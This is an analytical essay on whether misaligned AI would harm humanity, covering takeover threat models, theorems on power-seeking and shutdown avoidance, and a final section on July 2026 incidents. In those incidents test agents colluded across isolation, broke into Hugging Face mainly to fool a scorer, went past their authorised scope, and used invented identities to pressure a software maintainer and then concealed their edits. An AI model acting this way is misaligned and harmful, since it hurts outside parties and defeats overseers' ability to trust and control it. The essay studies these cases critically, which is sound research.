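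Yudkowsky and Soares develop this reply in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book. They distinguish a system that has all human values at a low weight from one that has only some human values. The first might give people a small but pleasant share of the future. The second could produce something terrible, however strongly it held the values it had. For example, a superintelligence that valued everything people do except novelty might find the best possible day and repeat it forever. (They don't expect this particular outcome, since engineers who could get that close could probably finish the job.)

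A system's other preferences can also distort its care for humans. Many people want to preserve nature, but if they had the technology, they might remove the parasites that eat animals alive, or at least give the animals an anaesthetic. A system that wanted to preserve humans might similarly want to change them first.

Even an AI that sincerely wanted people to get what they want could act on that wish in many ways. Yudkowsky and Soares give several examples. The system might grant every wish within a fixed energy budget until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes (tiny worms) because they are the most numerous animals.

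Christiano replies that this makes ordinary decency sound harder than it is. If people were trying to help some creatures and the creatures hated the help, most people would stop and try something else. They could often leave the creatures alone, and they wouldn't need a complete theory of what the creatures would want after long reflection.

This seems right about survival. Few human preferences are as strong, as widely shared or as easy to discover as the preference not to be killed, so a system that consulted people at all would probably learn it first. The examples of distorted care are more worrying as descriptions of life after a takeover. Soares moved partway towards this view during the exchange, coming to think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned system would keep people alive and change them to suit itself instead of killing them.

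### A weight or a rule

Everything so far treats care as a weight in a sum, which any large enough gain can outweigh. Many people don't treat killing that way. A man who would like to inherit his aunt's house never considers killing her, and he wouldn't start weighing her life against the house if it doubled in value.

An AI system with a rule that its plans must leave people alive would choose the best plan that met this condition. Suppose one plan scores 100 and kills everyone, while another scores 60 and kills nobody. A system that gave human survival a weight of 10 would choose the first plan, because the second would total only 70. The rule would exclude the first plan even if it scored a million. It would therefore protect people during a race or a takeover, when a small weight fails.

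One reader of Soares's post expects AI systems trained on human culture to develop a similar respect for the boundaries of creatures that already exist. Such a system wouldn't want to create humans if there weren't any, but it would respect the boundaries of any it found. That respect would also keep it from replacing people with imitations that need fewer resources, because making a million happy imitations elsewhere wouldn't excuse killing anyone. If the system built a more powerful optimiser, it would want the new one to respect the same boundaries.

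A rule against causing deaths is hard to specify. Almost any large project carries some tiny risk of killing someone, so a rule that allowed no risk would forbid nearly everything. A rule that allowed a one-in-a-million risk per action would let a system take a million such actions, and the chance of at least one disaster would then be about 63%. A rule against killing people deliberately would be easier to follow, but it would permit deaths that are only a side effect, such as those from the data centre's exhaust. Designers would also have to ensure that the rule survived further training, and nobody has shown how to do that for a superintelligence. A system that had such a rule would protect people better than one that gave them a small weight, but that doesn't make a system more likely to have the rule.

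### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt has tried to combine these considerations to estimate how many people would die if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power. He puts the average at about half of the people alive, and the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He calls his notes on this low-effort and very speculative.

He starts with industrial expansion, which he thinks would kill everyone if nothing motivated the AI systems to prevent it. He puts the chance of at least a small motivation at 85%, and the chance that a small motivation would be insufficient at 20%. That leaves

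$$0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.68$$

or about a 70% chance that slight care exists and is enough. He then allows for stronger care, which he thinks is about 30% likely, and for AI systems that don't want to expand quickly. After these adjustments, he gives industrial expansion a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance of killing everyone.

The rest of the danger comes from AI systems that actively want people dead or drastically altered, and from the takeover itself. He gives the first a 4% chance of causing extinction. He expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of humanity on average if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Overall, he expects about 35% of people to die in the cases where humanity survives, so the expected share of deaths is

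$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

His definition of death includes changing people without their consent in ways they would consider as bad as dying, so the estimate already covers some of the outcomes that worry Soares.

The figure of 85% matters most, and there is little evidence for it. It covers both AI systems that care about people themselves and those that spare people because somebody else, such as an alien civilisation, might reward them for it. One reader accepted the general structure of the argument but put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10 to 15%, reasoning that training that worked well enough to produce real care for people would probably have prevented the takeover too. Replacing 85% with 15% lowers the chance that slight care exists and is enough from 68% to 12%.

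In a comment on Soares's post, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that AI systems would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover. If that happened, he gave a two-thirds chance that they would kill everyone, which makes extinction after a takeover about 33% likely. He later lowered the 50% to perhaps 20%. These estimates are a reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain of extinction, but they are too uncertain to show that people would probably survive.

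### Surviving without control

A system could keep everyone alive and still make every important decision about the future. In the simple model, leaving the Earth its sunlight takes a weight of about $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$. Giving people half of all resources to use as they liked would take a weight of at least 0.5, about a billion times as much. A system with a weight between these two values would let people live but wouldn't share the rest equally. Even a weight of one in a thousand, which is strong care by Greenblatt's standard, would leave people with very little influence beyond Earth.

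Humans spared by a system that cared about them a little might not control much, even on Earth. The system might supervise them permanently to stop them from building a rival, and Shulman's police would be one way to do it. Their safety would also depend on the system continuing to care, because they could not make it keep a promise. Deer in a nature reserve are in a similar position. The wardens may feed them through a hard winter, but the wardens also decide how many deer the reserve holds and where its fences go.

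A system that cared slightly about people might not preserve the Earth as they know it. Greenblatt points out that it could boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter, which would use fewer resources than preserving the planet. Scanning people's brains and running the scans on computers might use even less, perhaps a trillionth of the system's resources. Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive being scanned, and many people would regard it as death.

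The two sides disagree less than their arguments suggest about how much losing control would matter, which is a question of values. Christiano thinks that handing the universe to AI systems would be a grave and irreversible decision even if nobody died. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be a tragedy for humanity to live on in a "terrarium" when it could have filled the stars with life. Soares says he hasn't thought much about whether people might get such a small future, because he considers it unimportant compared with who controls the rest of the universe.

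Shulman objects that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about what happens to distant galaxies. Telling them they will almost certainly die, if that isn't true, could frighten them into supporting a cause they care less about. Soares suspects that, with more thought, people would find they care about more than pleasant lives for themselves and their families. He also insists that he expects people to die.

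## Whether most goals lead to conflict with people

Minsky's machine took the power grid to look for a proof, and Bostrom's took the Earth to make paperclips. Both of these goals would cause trouble, but some goals wouldn't. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow describes a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It would have no use for spare computers or your atoms, because collecting them would delay the milk.

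How widely the argument applies depends on what share of a system's possible goals are like making paperclips rather than fetching milk. Instrumental convergence is the usual reason for expecting most to be like making paperclips, but people use the term for several claims of very different strength.

### Three claims in one thesis

In 2012, Bostrom wrote that some instrumental goals are convergent because achieving them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations. He concluded that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Thorstad separates the two halves of this statement and adds a stronger claim, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs:

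1. Some things, such as money or computing power, would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. They would be likely to pursue them so far that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence could get resources with so little trouble that it would always be worth doing. Gallow objects that what counts as trouble depends on what an agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about the machine's desires. A machine that wanted never to stop calculating digits of π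 would count even a short break as a loss.

Thorstad makes a similar point about harming other people. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue money to some extent, if only by working for a salary, but far fewer would seriously harm others for it, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity. An AI system with several goals might likewise find power useful but refuse to harm people to get it.

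The example works because some of Thorstad's goals concern other people. A machine that wanted paperclips, staples and drawing pins would have several goals but no reason to spare the bank. So having several goals protects people only if at least one goal gives them weight, and premise 1 assumes that none does. The objection is strong against the claim that most capable agents would disempower humanity, but it doesn't affect the conditional claim about indifferent agents.

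Even the weakest of the three claims depends on what it means to help with a goal. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that accepting either a probability-based or a fit-based account of this undermines the alarming conclusion. The formal models avoid part of this dispute because their agents compare the expected scores of whole plans.

### Two rooms and an off switch

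Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem on the subject in 2021, in *Optimal policies tend to seek power*. In their model, an agent moves step by step among a finite set of states. Each state $s$ has a reward $R(s)$, which the agent receives whenever it is there. Later rewards count for less, so the total value of a path is

$$V = R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

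where $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. The closer $\gamma$ is to 1, the more patient the agent.

Thorstad explains the theorem with an example from the paper. The agent can first enter the room on the left, enter the room on the right, or shut itself down permanently. Once it enters a room, it can't leave. Each room has an entrance and two inner states, and the agent can move between the inner states any number of times. In the right room, it can also stay in either inner state indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay in only one and has to leave the other at the next step.

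Suppose shutdown has a reward of 3, each inner state on the left has 2, each inner state on the right has 1, and every other state has 0. A patient agent shuts itself down, because it then gets 3 at every step.

Turner and colleagues don't claim to know which rewards an agent will have. They take a set of rewards and count what happens when the same numbers are attached to the states in different ways. If the zeros stay where they are, there are 30 ways to arrange the other five rewards. The table shows the results for an agent that cares only about its long-run average. (The counts and averages are worked out from Thorstad's rewards and do not appear in his paper.)

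| First move | Arrangements in which it is the single best move | Best long-run reward available, averaged over all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Right room | 12 | 2.3 |
| Left room | 9 | 2.05 |
| Shutdown | 6 | 1.8 |

In the other three arrangements, at least two moves tie.

The right room must be best in at least as many arrangements as shutdown. If shutdown is best in an arrangement, swapping its reward with that of one of the right room's two inner states makes the right room best, because the agent can go to that state, stay there, and get the reward shutdown used to give. So each of the six arrangements that favour shutdown has a partner that favours the right room. The right room is also best in the six arrangements where its other inner state has the 3, and the swap doesn't pair these with arrangements that favour shutdown.

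The general theorem says when one position offers more options than another. Position A offers at least as many options as position B if the states can be relabelled so that every pattern of visits available from B is also available from A. At least as many arrangements of the rewards then give A more power than B as the reverse. Turner and colleagues define power as

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s) - R(s)\right]$$

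Here $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent can collect starting from $s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the reward functions it might have. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the factor in front keeps the result finite for very patient agents. The last column of the table gives the power of the agent in the example.

Shutdown is rarely the best choice because it leaves the agent only one option, staying shut down. If the right room had 99 states where the agent could stay, and every state, including shutdown, had a different reward, shutdown would be the best choice in only 1 in 100 arrangements of those rewards.

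The 2021 theorem is about agents that plan perfectly. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the result to a wide range of imperfect decision-makers that are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing their settings can direct them towards different outcomes. According to Turner, useful training processes often have this property, and the tendency to seek power gets stronger as more power is at stake. He predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI system an incentive to take over the world, even without ill will.

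### From avoiding shutdown to harming people

Turner's prediction goes well beyond avoiding shutdown. Thorstad calls this *premise shifting*, because the theorem supports a different claim from the one the argument for catastrophe needs. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't switch off a system that was already carrying out a catastrophic plan, but it doesn't show that the system would have such a plan.

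In the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Thorstad considers two arguments for this conjecture and finds both incomplete. The first is that an agent has an interest in keeping its options open. But disempowering people could close off options, since fewer agents would be left to deal with, and an agent might value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that an agent has an interest in power. But power in the theorem is only an agent's ability to achieve its own goals, and it could seek power to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

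The best reply is that Turner also expects conflict because "there are only so many resources to go around". If an agent's options depend on energy that people also need, keeping its options open can mean taking that energy. This is premise 3 again, and it depends on facts about energy that aren't part of the theorem. Together, the theorem and the shared resource make a reasonable case for conflict with a system that gives people no weight, but not with one that gives them substantial weight, because harming people would lower its score.

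### Dreamland

Thorstad also argues that the theorem proves too much. Suppose that developers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, each standing for something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than either room, so the theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour going there.

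If most agents would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them safe. But if a sophisticated agent would see that all of Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly, then counting states is a poor guide to what such agents do, and we can infer little about whether an agent would avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer.

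A defender of the theorem can accept that answer and count only differences that matter to the agent. Minsky's machine gets no proof in Dreamland, however many kinds of sheep it counts there, and no proof when it is switched off, so it has the same reason to avoid both. But the defender has now assumed that the machine's goal concerns the world outside it. That assumption is modest, since people mostly build systems to get things done outside them, but the theorem was supposed to work without assumptions about the goal. Thorstad thinks arguments for power-seeking generally need more substantive assumptions than their supporters have acknowledged.

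### What other goals say about this one

An agent acts on the goal it actually has, even if most ways of reassigning its values among the possible outcomes would lead it to avoid shutdown. Thorstad gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one.

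Adding more crimes makes this clearer. If he could also blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500), there would be 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and 18 of them would favour a crime. The share of relabellings that favour a crime would rise from a half to three quarters, but his chance of committing one would hardly change. This is because upbringing and moral learning shaped his values, and neither works by picking a relabelling at random.

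Training does a similar job for an AI system, so the disagreement is really about how reliably training works. Thorstad himself describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys too, and in places with plenty of them it collected keys and ignored the chests. So a goal close to the intended one can take its place without anybody choosing it. He points out that the agent was very simple, and that any current language model could explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake. No known case of this kind comes close to the degree of failure that the argument for catastrophe needs, in his view. (A model that can explain the mistake might still make it, as with GPT-4o's answer about tumours.)

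Turner's extended theorem is somewhat more relevant to training because it concerns the settings of a decision-making process. But it too is based on a count of the possible settings, which doesn't show which ones developers will choose. Thorstad (2024) argues that a theorem that leaves out what designers do can show at most that designers need to use some judgement. That seems right, but they could still use it badly.

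### Desires picked at random

Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis by taking its starting point literally. If we can't infer anything about an agent's goals from its intelligence, we can treat a superintelligence's desires as if they were picked at random. Gallow assigns each possible world a number for how well it satisfies those desires. We expect the same number for every world, our uncertainty is symmetric around it, and the numbers are independent of one another. Because agents in this model may also care about their own acts, worlds count as different whenever the agent acts differently in them, so two acts never lead to the same world.

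For a one-off choice between any two acts, Gallow proves that an agent like this is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. If the choice was between seizing a power grid and leaving it alone, the chance that it preferred seizing it would be 50%. With three or more acts to choose from, or with a series of choices, he finds three biases:

- **Leaving less to chance.** If the desires follow a normal distribution, the agent is more likely to choose acts with predictable results. Gallow illustrates this with three acts that have 38%, 33% and 29% chances of being chosen.
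- **Keeping its desires.** Suppose an agent that keeps its desires can later choose freely between two prizes, while one that changes them will certainly take the first prize. The agent compares the better of two worlds with a single world. If we are equally uncertain about all three, it keeps its desires two times in three.
- **Having more choices later.** Suppose the agent can take today's prize or wait for a different one tomorrow, and so on for 100 days. Today's prize is the best of the 100 only 1% of the time, so the agent almost always waits.

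He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. A bias towards having more choices can even work against survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, and it faces the same choice again whenever it survives. Other things being equal, it will probably play, because most of its possible plans begin that way. People might also give a machine more decisions to make, in which case killing them would reduce its later choices.

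A bias toward an act also doesn't make that act likely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

This is a good argument against deriving a forecast from ignorance about a system's goals. It is much weaker against the claim that a system would work against human goals if it were indifferent to human values, because the model practically excludes indifference. An indifferent machine gives the same score to two worlds that differ only in whether people live or die. Gallow's method assigns those two scores independently, so the chance that they are exactly equal is zero. Nearly every agent in the model therefore cares whether people live, and for any such pair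 of worlds, half of the agents prefer that they do. Minsky's machine, which gives the same score to every world with a proof, is not among these agents.

### Power as a wider range of outcomes

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) agrees with Gallow and Thorstad that existing arguments for the thesis fall short, but he thinks it still contains some truth. He models an agent as moving through a decision tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. Each strategy for the tree gives a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent gains power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

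The agent always maximises its expected utility, and we know almost nothing about its utility function. Tarsney assumes only that we don't expect any outcome to be better for it than another, that no utility function is ruled out, and that it isn't indifferent to everything. He then compares a position A with a position B under four definitions of power:

| A gives the agent more power than B if | What the agent chooses |
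|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and others too | A is more likely than B |
| A offers a wider range than B in every direction | A, with probability 1 |
| A offers every lottery that B does, and others too, once some outcomes trade places | A is at least as likely as B |
| A offers a wider range than B in every direction, once some outcomes trade places | A is more likely than B |

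Survival usually counts as a gain in power under these definitions, because a destroyed machine can't act, while a surviving one can either act or do nothing. Free information counts too, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. All-purpose resources such as money and computing power may expand an agent's options in every direction, though Tarsney admits that this takes quite a bit of idealisation.

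The results also imply that agents may take risks for power. Suppose an agent can expect a utility of 0.9 from a strong position and 0.6 from a weak one, and that trying to reach the strong position carries a probability $p$ of an outcome worth 0. It tries if $0.9(1-p) > 0.6$, which means whenever $p$ is below a third. (These numbers are illustrative.)

Gallow warns that anyone can make the thesis true by defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up. Power in that sense is useful, but so is anything else one can have without giving anything up, even birthday candles. Tarsney agrees that his simplest results are fairly elementary, and adds that real choices rarely if ever fit them, because nearly every act closes off something that another act leaves open.

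Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what such an agent will choose. The proof uses two kinds of agent and four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving the other three with a sixth each.

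| Agent | Value of eliminating one outcome | Value of boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome wants to be able to avoid it, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants to be able to bring it about. We'd have to know something about a system's goals to predict which position it would prefer.

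This problem shrinks as the available power grows. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so whatever its goals, no other position could be better for it. Near-absolute power would be almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict more about a system with a good chance of gaining such power than about one in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything similar and trying to gain power is risky.

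Tarsney and Gallow reach different results largely because their agents can care about different things. In Tarsney's model, two acts can lead to the same outcome, so one act can make possible every outcome that another does, and more. This can't happen in Gallow's model, where agents also care about the acts themselves and so no two acts share an outcome. Gallow's model would better fit a system trained to avoid certain acts, such as deceiving its operators, while Tarsney's would better fit an indifferent paperclip maximiser.

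More power for one agent also doesn't have to mean less for another. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza, each so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. By his definition, they all have absolute power over the pizza. One agent's power comes at least partly at another's expense when they want different things and won't defer to each other. An indifferent system wouldn't defer to people for their sake, so it is likely to become a rival wherever its plans conflict with theirs.

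### Whether a rational agent has to keep its goal

Bostrom and Omohundro also expect a rational system to protect its goal from change, which would make the system harder to correct. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require a system to protect its goal. Suppose a machine tries to make paperclips until ten o'clock and then drops the goal. It doesn't seem to be irrational at any moment, because it does what it can to make paperclips for as long as it has that goal. Once it has dropped the goal, it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has.

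But the machine can itself choose whether to change its goal. If somebody offered at 9.59 to rewrite its goal, an optimiser would usually refuse, for the reason Häggström gave.

The argument by Ward, Semler and their co-author is therefore more convincing about agents whose goals drift or lapse than about an optimiser that deliberately chooses whether to change, which is what Premise 2 describes. If real systems gave up their goals easily, they would be easier to correct and less likely to resist human interference for long. But a system needs to keep its goal only long enough to do the damage, which might be one summer if the damage is draining a reservoir.

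### Values that come from evolution

The theorems all assume that an agent's goals can be expressed as a single score. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that no realistic agent could work like this. Living things have to keep many things within limits at once, such as temperature, energy and water, or they die. They evolved tastes, fears and other quick signals that rule out dangerous options in advance, so an animal can spit out a bitter berry without calculating its chance of survival.

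Heylighen thinks that intelligence depends on such values, because without them an agent would have too much to consider. With about 30 possible moves at each turn and 60 turns in a game, chess has roughly $30^{60}$, or $4 \times 10^{88}$, possible sequences of play. The real world has no such limit on what might happen next, so an agent can't examine everything that could be relevant to a decision. This is called the *frame problem*. Because an agent needs values to decide what to ignore, Heylighen concludes that intelligence can't be separated from values, and that agents won't converge on power as an instrumental goal.

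He adds that large language models have no drive of their own to survive, dominate or compete for resources. They get their goals from users, and they avoid the frame problem by predicting plausible continuations of human text. That text mostly reflects ordinary morality, so the models absorb human values along with human knowledge.

The argument from the frame problem shows that no system can maximise a score perfectly in the real world, but a system might still pursue one well enough to do harm. Stockfish can't examine $10^{88}$ sequences either, but it beats every human player by using a rough measure of which positions look promising. It uses that measure to decide what to ignore, which is the role Heylighen says values must play, yet the measure gives no weight to anything outside the game. So intelligence may need values of some sort without needing any that concern people.

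His point about human text is stronger. If a system gets both its competence and its priorities from human writing, treating its goals as random is a mistake. The point is weaker if developers then train the system to succeed at tasks, since that training could reward behaviour that human writers would condemn.

A system can also cause trouble without any drive for power or survival, while pursuing an ordinary goal that a user gave it. Heylighen himself worries that a model trying to help a user who is about to lose their job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, though he expects guardrails to prevent such obvious wrongs.

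### How much convergence the argument needs

The argument for harm as a side effect requires only a goal that uses something people need and a system able to take it, which premises 3 and 4 already supply. It doesn't depend on general convergence. The data centre takes the farmers' reservoir because its own plan uses the water, and the farmers lose that water whether or not most other goals would have needed less.

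An AI system indifferent to human values has a strong incentive to resist shutdown mainly when its goal takes a long time to achieve, so indifference alone isn't enough to produce deliberate opposition. Incentives converge mainly among long-term goals, and this convergence doesn't require every system with such a goal to seek as much power as it can get.

A forecast about systems whose goals nobody knows depends much more on how common such goals are. Even then, "most" may be more than the argument needs. Suppose that one goal in ten would lead a capable, indifferent system to take something people can't do without. If developers built 20 such systems with unrelated goals, the chance that at least one would do so is

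$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

If similar training gave all 20 the same goal, the chance would be only 10%.

Companies have commercial reasons to build AI systems that run factories, manage investments or carry out research for months at a time. More energy, money and computing power would help with nearly all of that work. Because developers don't pick goals at random, goals that extra resources would help with could be common among those people pay for, even if they are rare among all possible goals.

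## Evidence from the behaviour of AI systems

AI systems were causing side effects long before they could hold a conversation. In 2016, OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game by collecting points. It circled a lagoon hitting targets that kept reappearing instead of finishing the race, because this scored more, and it rammed other boats and caught fire along the way. The same year, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues listed side effects as one of five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, using the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Other researchers later built small grid worlds, including one where an agent could take a shorter route by pushing a box into a corner it could never be moved out of. These agents had no information about what people might object to, but language models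 have learned a great deal about it, so ignorance of human values can't fully explain the harm that language models do.

### Three readings of the same harm

An AI agent that harms somebody while doing a task may have given that person's interests no weight. It may not have realised that it was affecting anyone. Or it may have cared about the person, but less than it cared about the task. Suppose an agent takes a harmful shortcut whenever

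$$g > w \times h$$

where $g$ is how much the shortcut raises its chance of success, $h$ is the harm it expects to do to other people, and $w$ is the weight it gives to that harm. An indifferent agent has $w = 0$. For an agent that doesn't realise it is affecting anyone, $h = 0$. An agent that cares but puts the task first has positive values for both, with a product smaller than $g$. All three take the shortcut, so the harm itself doesn't show which kind of agent did it.

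An experimenter could tell them apart by changing the situation. Suppose the shortcut raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% and costs five people a day's work. An agent that gives each person's lost day a weight of 0.01 takes the shortcut, because 0.10 is more than 0.05. If 20 people would lose a day's work, that agent refuses, because 0.10 is less than 0.20. An indifferent agent takes the shortcut either way. (These numbers are illustrative.)

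| Change to the situation | Gives others no weight | Did not realise they were affected | Cared, but the task prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent whom it will harm | Carries on | May stop | Carries on, because it already knew |
| Make the harm much worse | Carries on | Carries on unless it finds out | Stops at some point |
| Make the shortcut less useful, but not useless | Carries on | Carries on | Stops at some point |
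| Offer a harmless method that works equally well | Might use either | Might use either | Uses the harmless one |

An agent might also stop because worse harm is easier to notice and it expects to fail the task if somebody catches it, so the experimenter has to keep the chance of getting caught the same however bad the harm is. The agent also has to believe that the people are real, which is hard to arrange in a test and to check afterwards.

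### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attackers obtained private code and database records from its servers.

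Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research studied the incident over six days at OpenAI's offices (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' *chains of thought*, the text a model writes as it reasons about what to do. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that the models were running under reduced safeguards and that their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

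The trouble started with impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its programs cannot be exploited in the required way. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. They thought Hugging Face might hold information about how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

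Wijk and colleagues looked at the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
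| Resetting the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

AI models produced these counts from the transcripts, and the investigators didn't have time to check them carefully. For around 60% of the agents, understanding the scorer seemed to be the main reason. Nothing in the table suggests that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), an employee who helped write the company's own account similarly said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious.

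### What the agents knew and what held them back

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the exercise. METR (2025) had already found that models cheated in its tests even though they were aware that users didn't want them to.

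Someone can know that an act breaks the rules without knowing that it hurts anybody. An employee who prints party invitations at the office may know it isn't allowed but think that nobody loses by it. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face might also have thought that nobody would lose by what they did, but others clearly didn't. One decided not to reboot or delete the company's machines because of what it called huge ethical risks, though it went on using credentials it had no right to. It is therefore hard to explain the whole attack by saying that the agents didn't realise they were affecting anyone.

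That leaves indifference and care that was too weak. The best evidence of some care is that a few agents limited what they did. One recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join. Another, which had gained access to an email account, considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It first asked the other agents for consent, and dropped the plan when one of them vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). But the vetoing agent went by the same name as the one that had found the credentials for the attack. It apparently had something like a rule against deceiving people by email, but no equally strong rule against breaking into their servers.

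Such restraint was rare. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours before the attack joined it. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. One agent admitted that the attack was out of scope but reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking. It could have reasoned this way whether it gave Hugging Face's interests no weight or a little.

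The agents cared about one another's success, or at least acted as if they did. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help hundreds of others. A system that maximised a single score and ignored everything else would be unlikely to do this. One OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents had learned to collaborate in training. If so, training can make an agent care about some parties and not others, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this division.

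The volunteers' willingness to fail also bears on the claim that agents would protect themselves. Many of them thought they had already ruined their chance of passing, and one concluded that sacrificing itself was rational because its own prospects were near zero. Survival was useful to these agents as long as it served another goal, as the argument about instrumental goals predicts. That argument doesn't predict that they would help strangers once they could no longer achieve their own goal.

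Hugging Face was in much the same position as the farmers whose reservoir the data centre drained, because it had something the agents were trying to get. When the company's automated defences blocked the agents, the agents looked for ways around them. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Most of their attempts at concealment were aimed at the automated scorer, although some agents described malicious changes to Hugging Face's code in terms that made the changes look routine.

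### Pressure on a software maintainer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident in the same month. It had set agents a cyber security challenge on a simulated network and deliberately left them connected to the internet, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

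Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and messages on a public website that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used these identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but thought that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

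This case is clearer evidence of opposition than the attack on Hugging Face. Like the county inspector, the maintainer was someone the agent had to get past for its plan to succeed. Fischer and colleagues' test is how an agent responds when its victim escapes the expected effect, and this agent responded to the maintainer's caution by trying harder to overcome it. AISI had not asked for deception and saw it as a by-product of the agent trying to finish the challenge. So an agent with no apparent ill will can still set out to defeat a particular person.

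It is much less clear whether the agent knew that the maintainer was a real person, and AISI says that its evidence is mixed. If the agent took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, it may have thought that nobody would be harmed. Its attempts to hide what it had done don't settle the question, because someone playing a spy in a game also hides from the other players. A better clue would be what the agent did after finding strong evidence that the maintainer was real, because an agent that had misunderstood the situation and cared about people would stop at that point.

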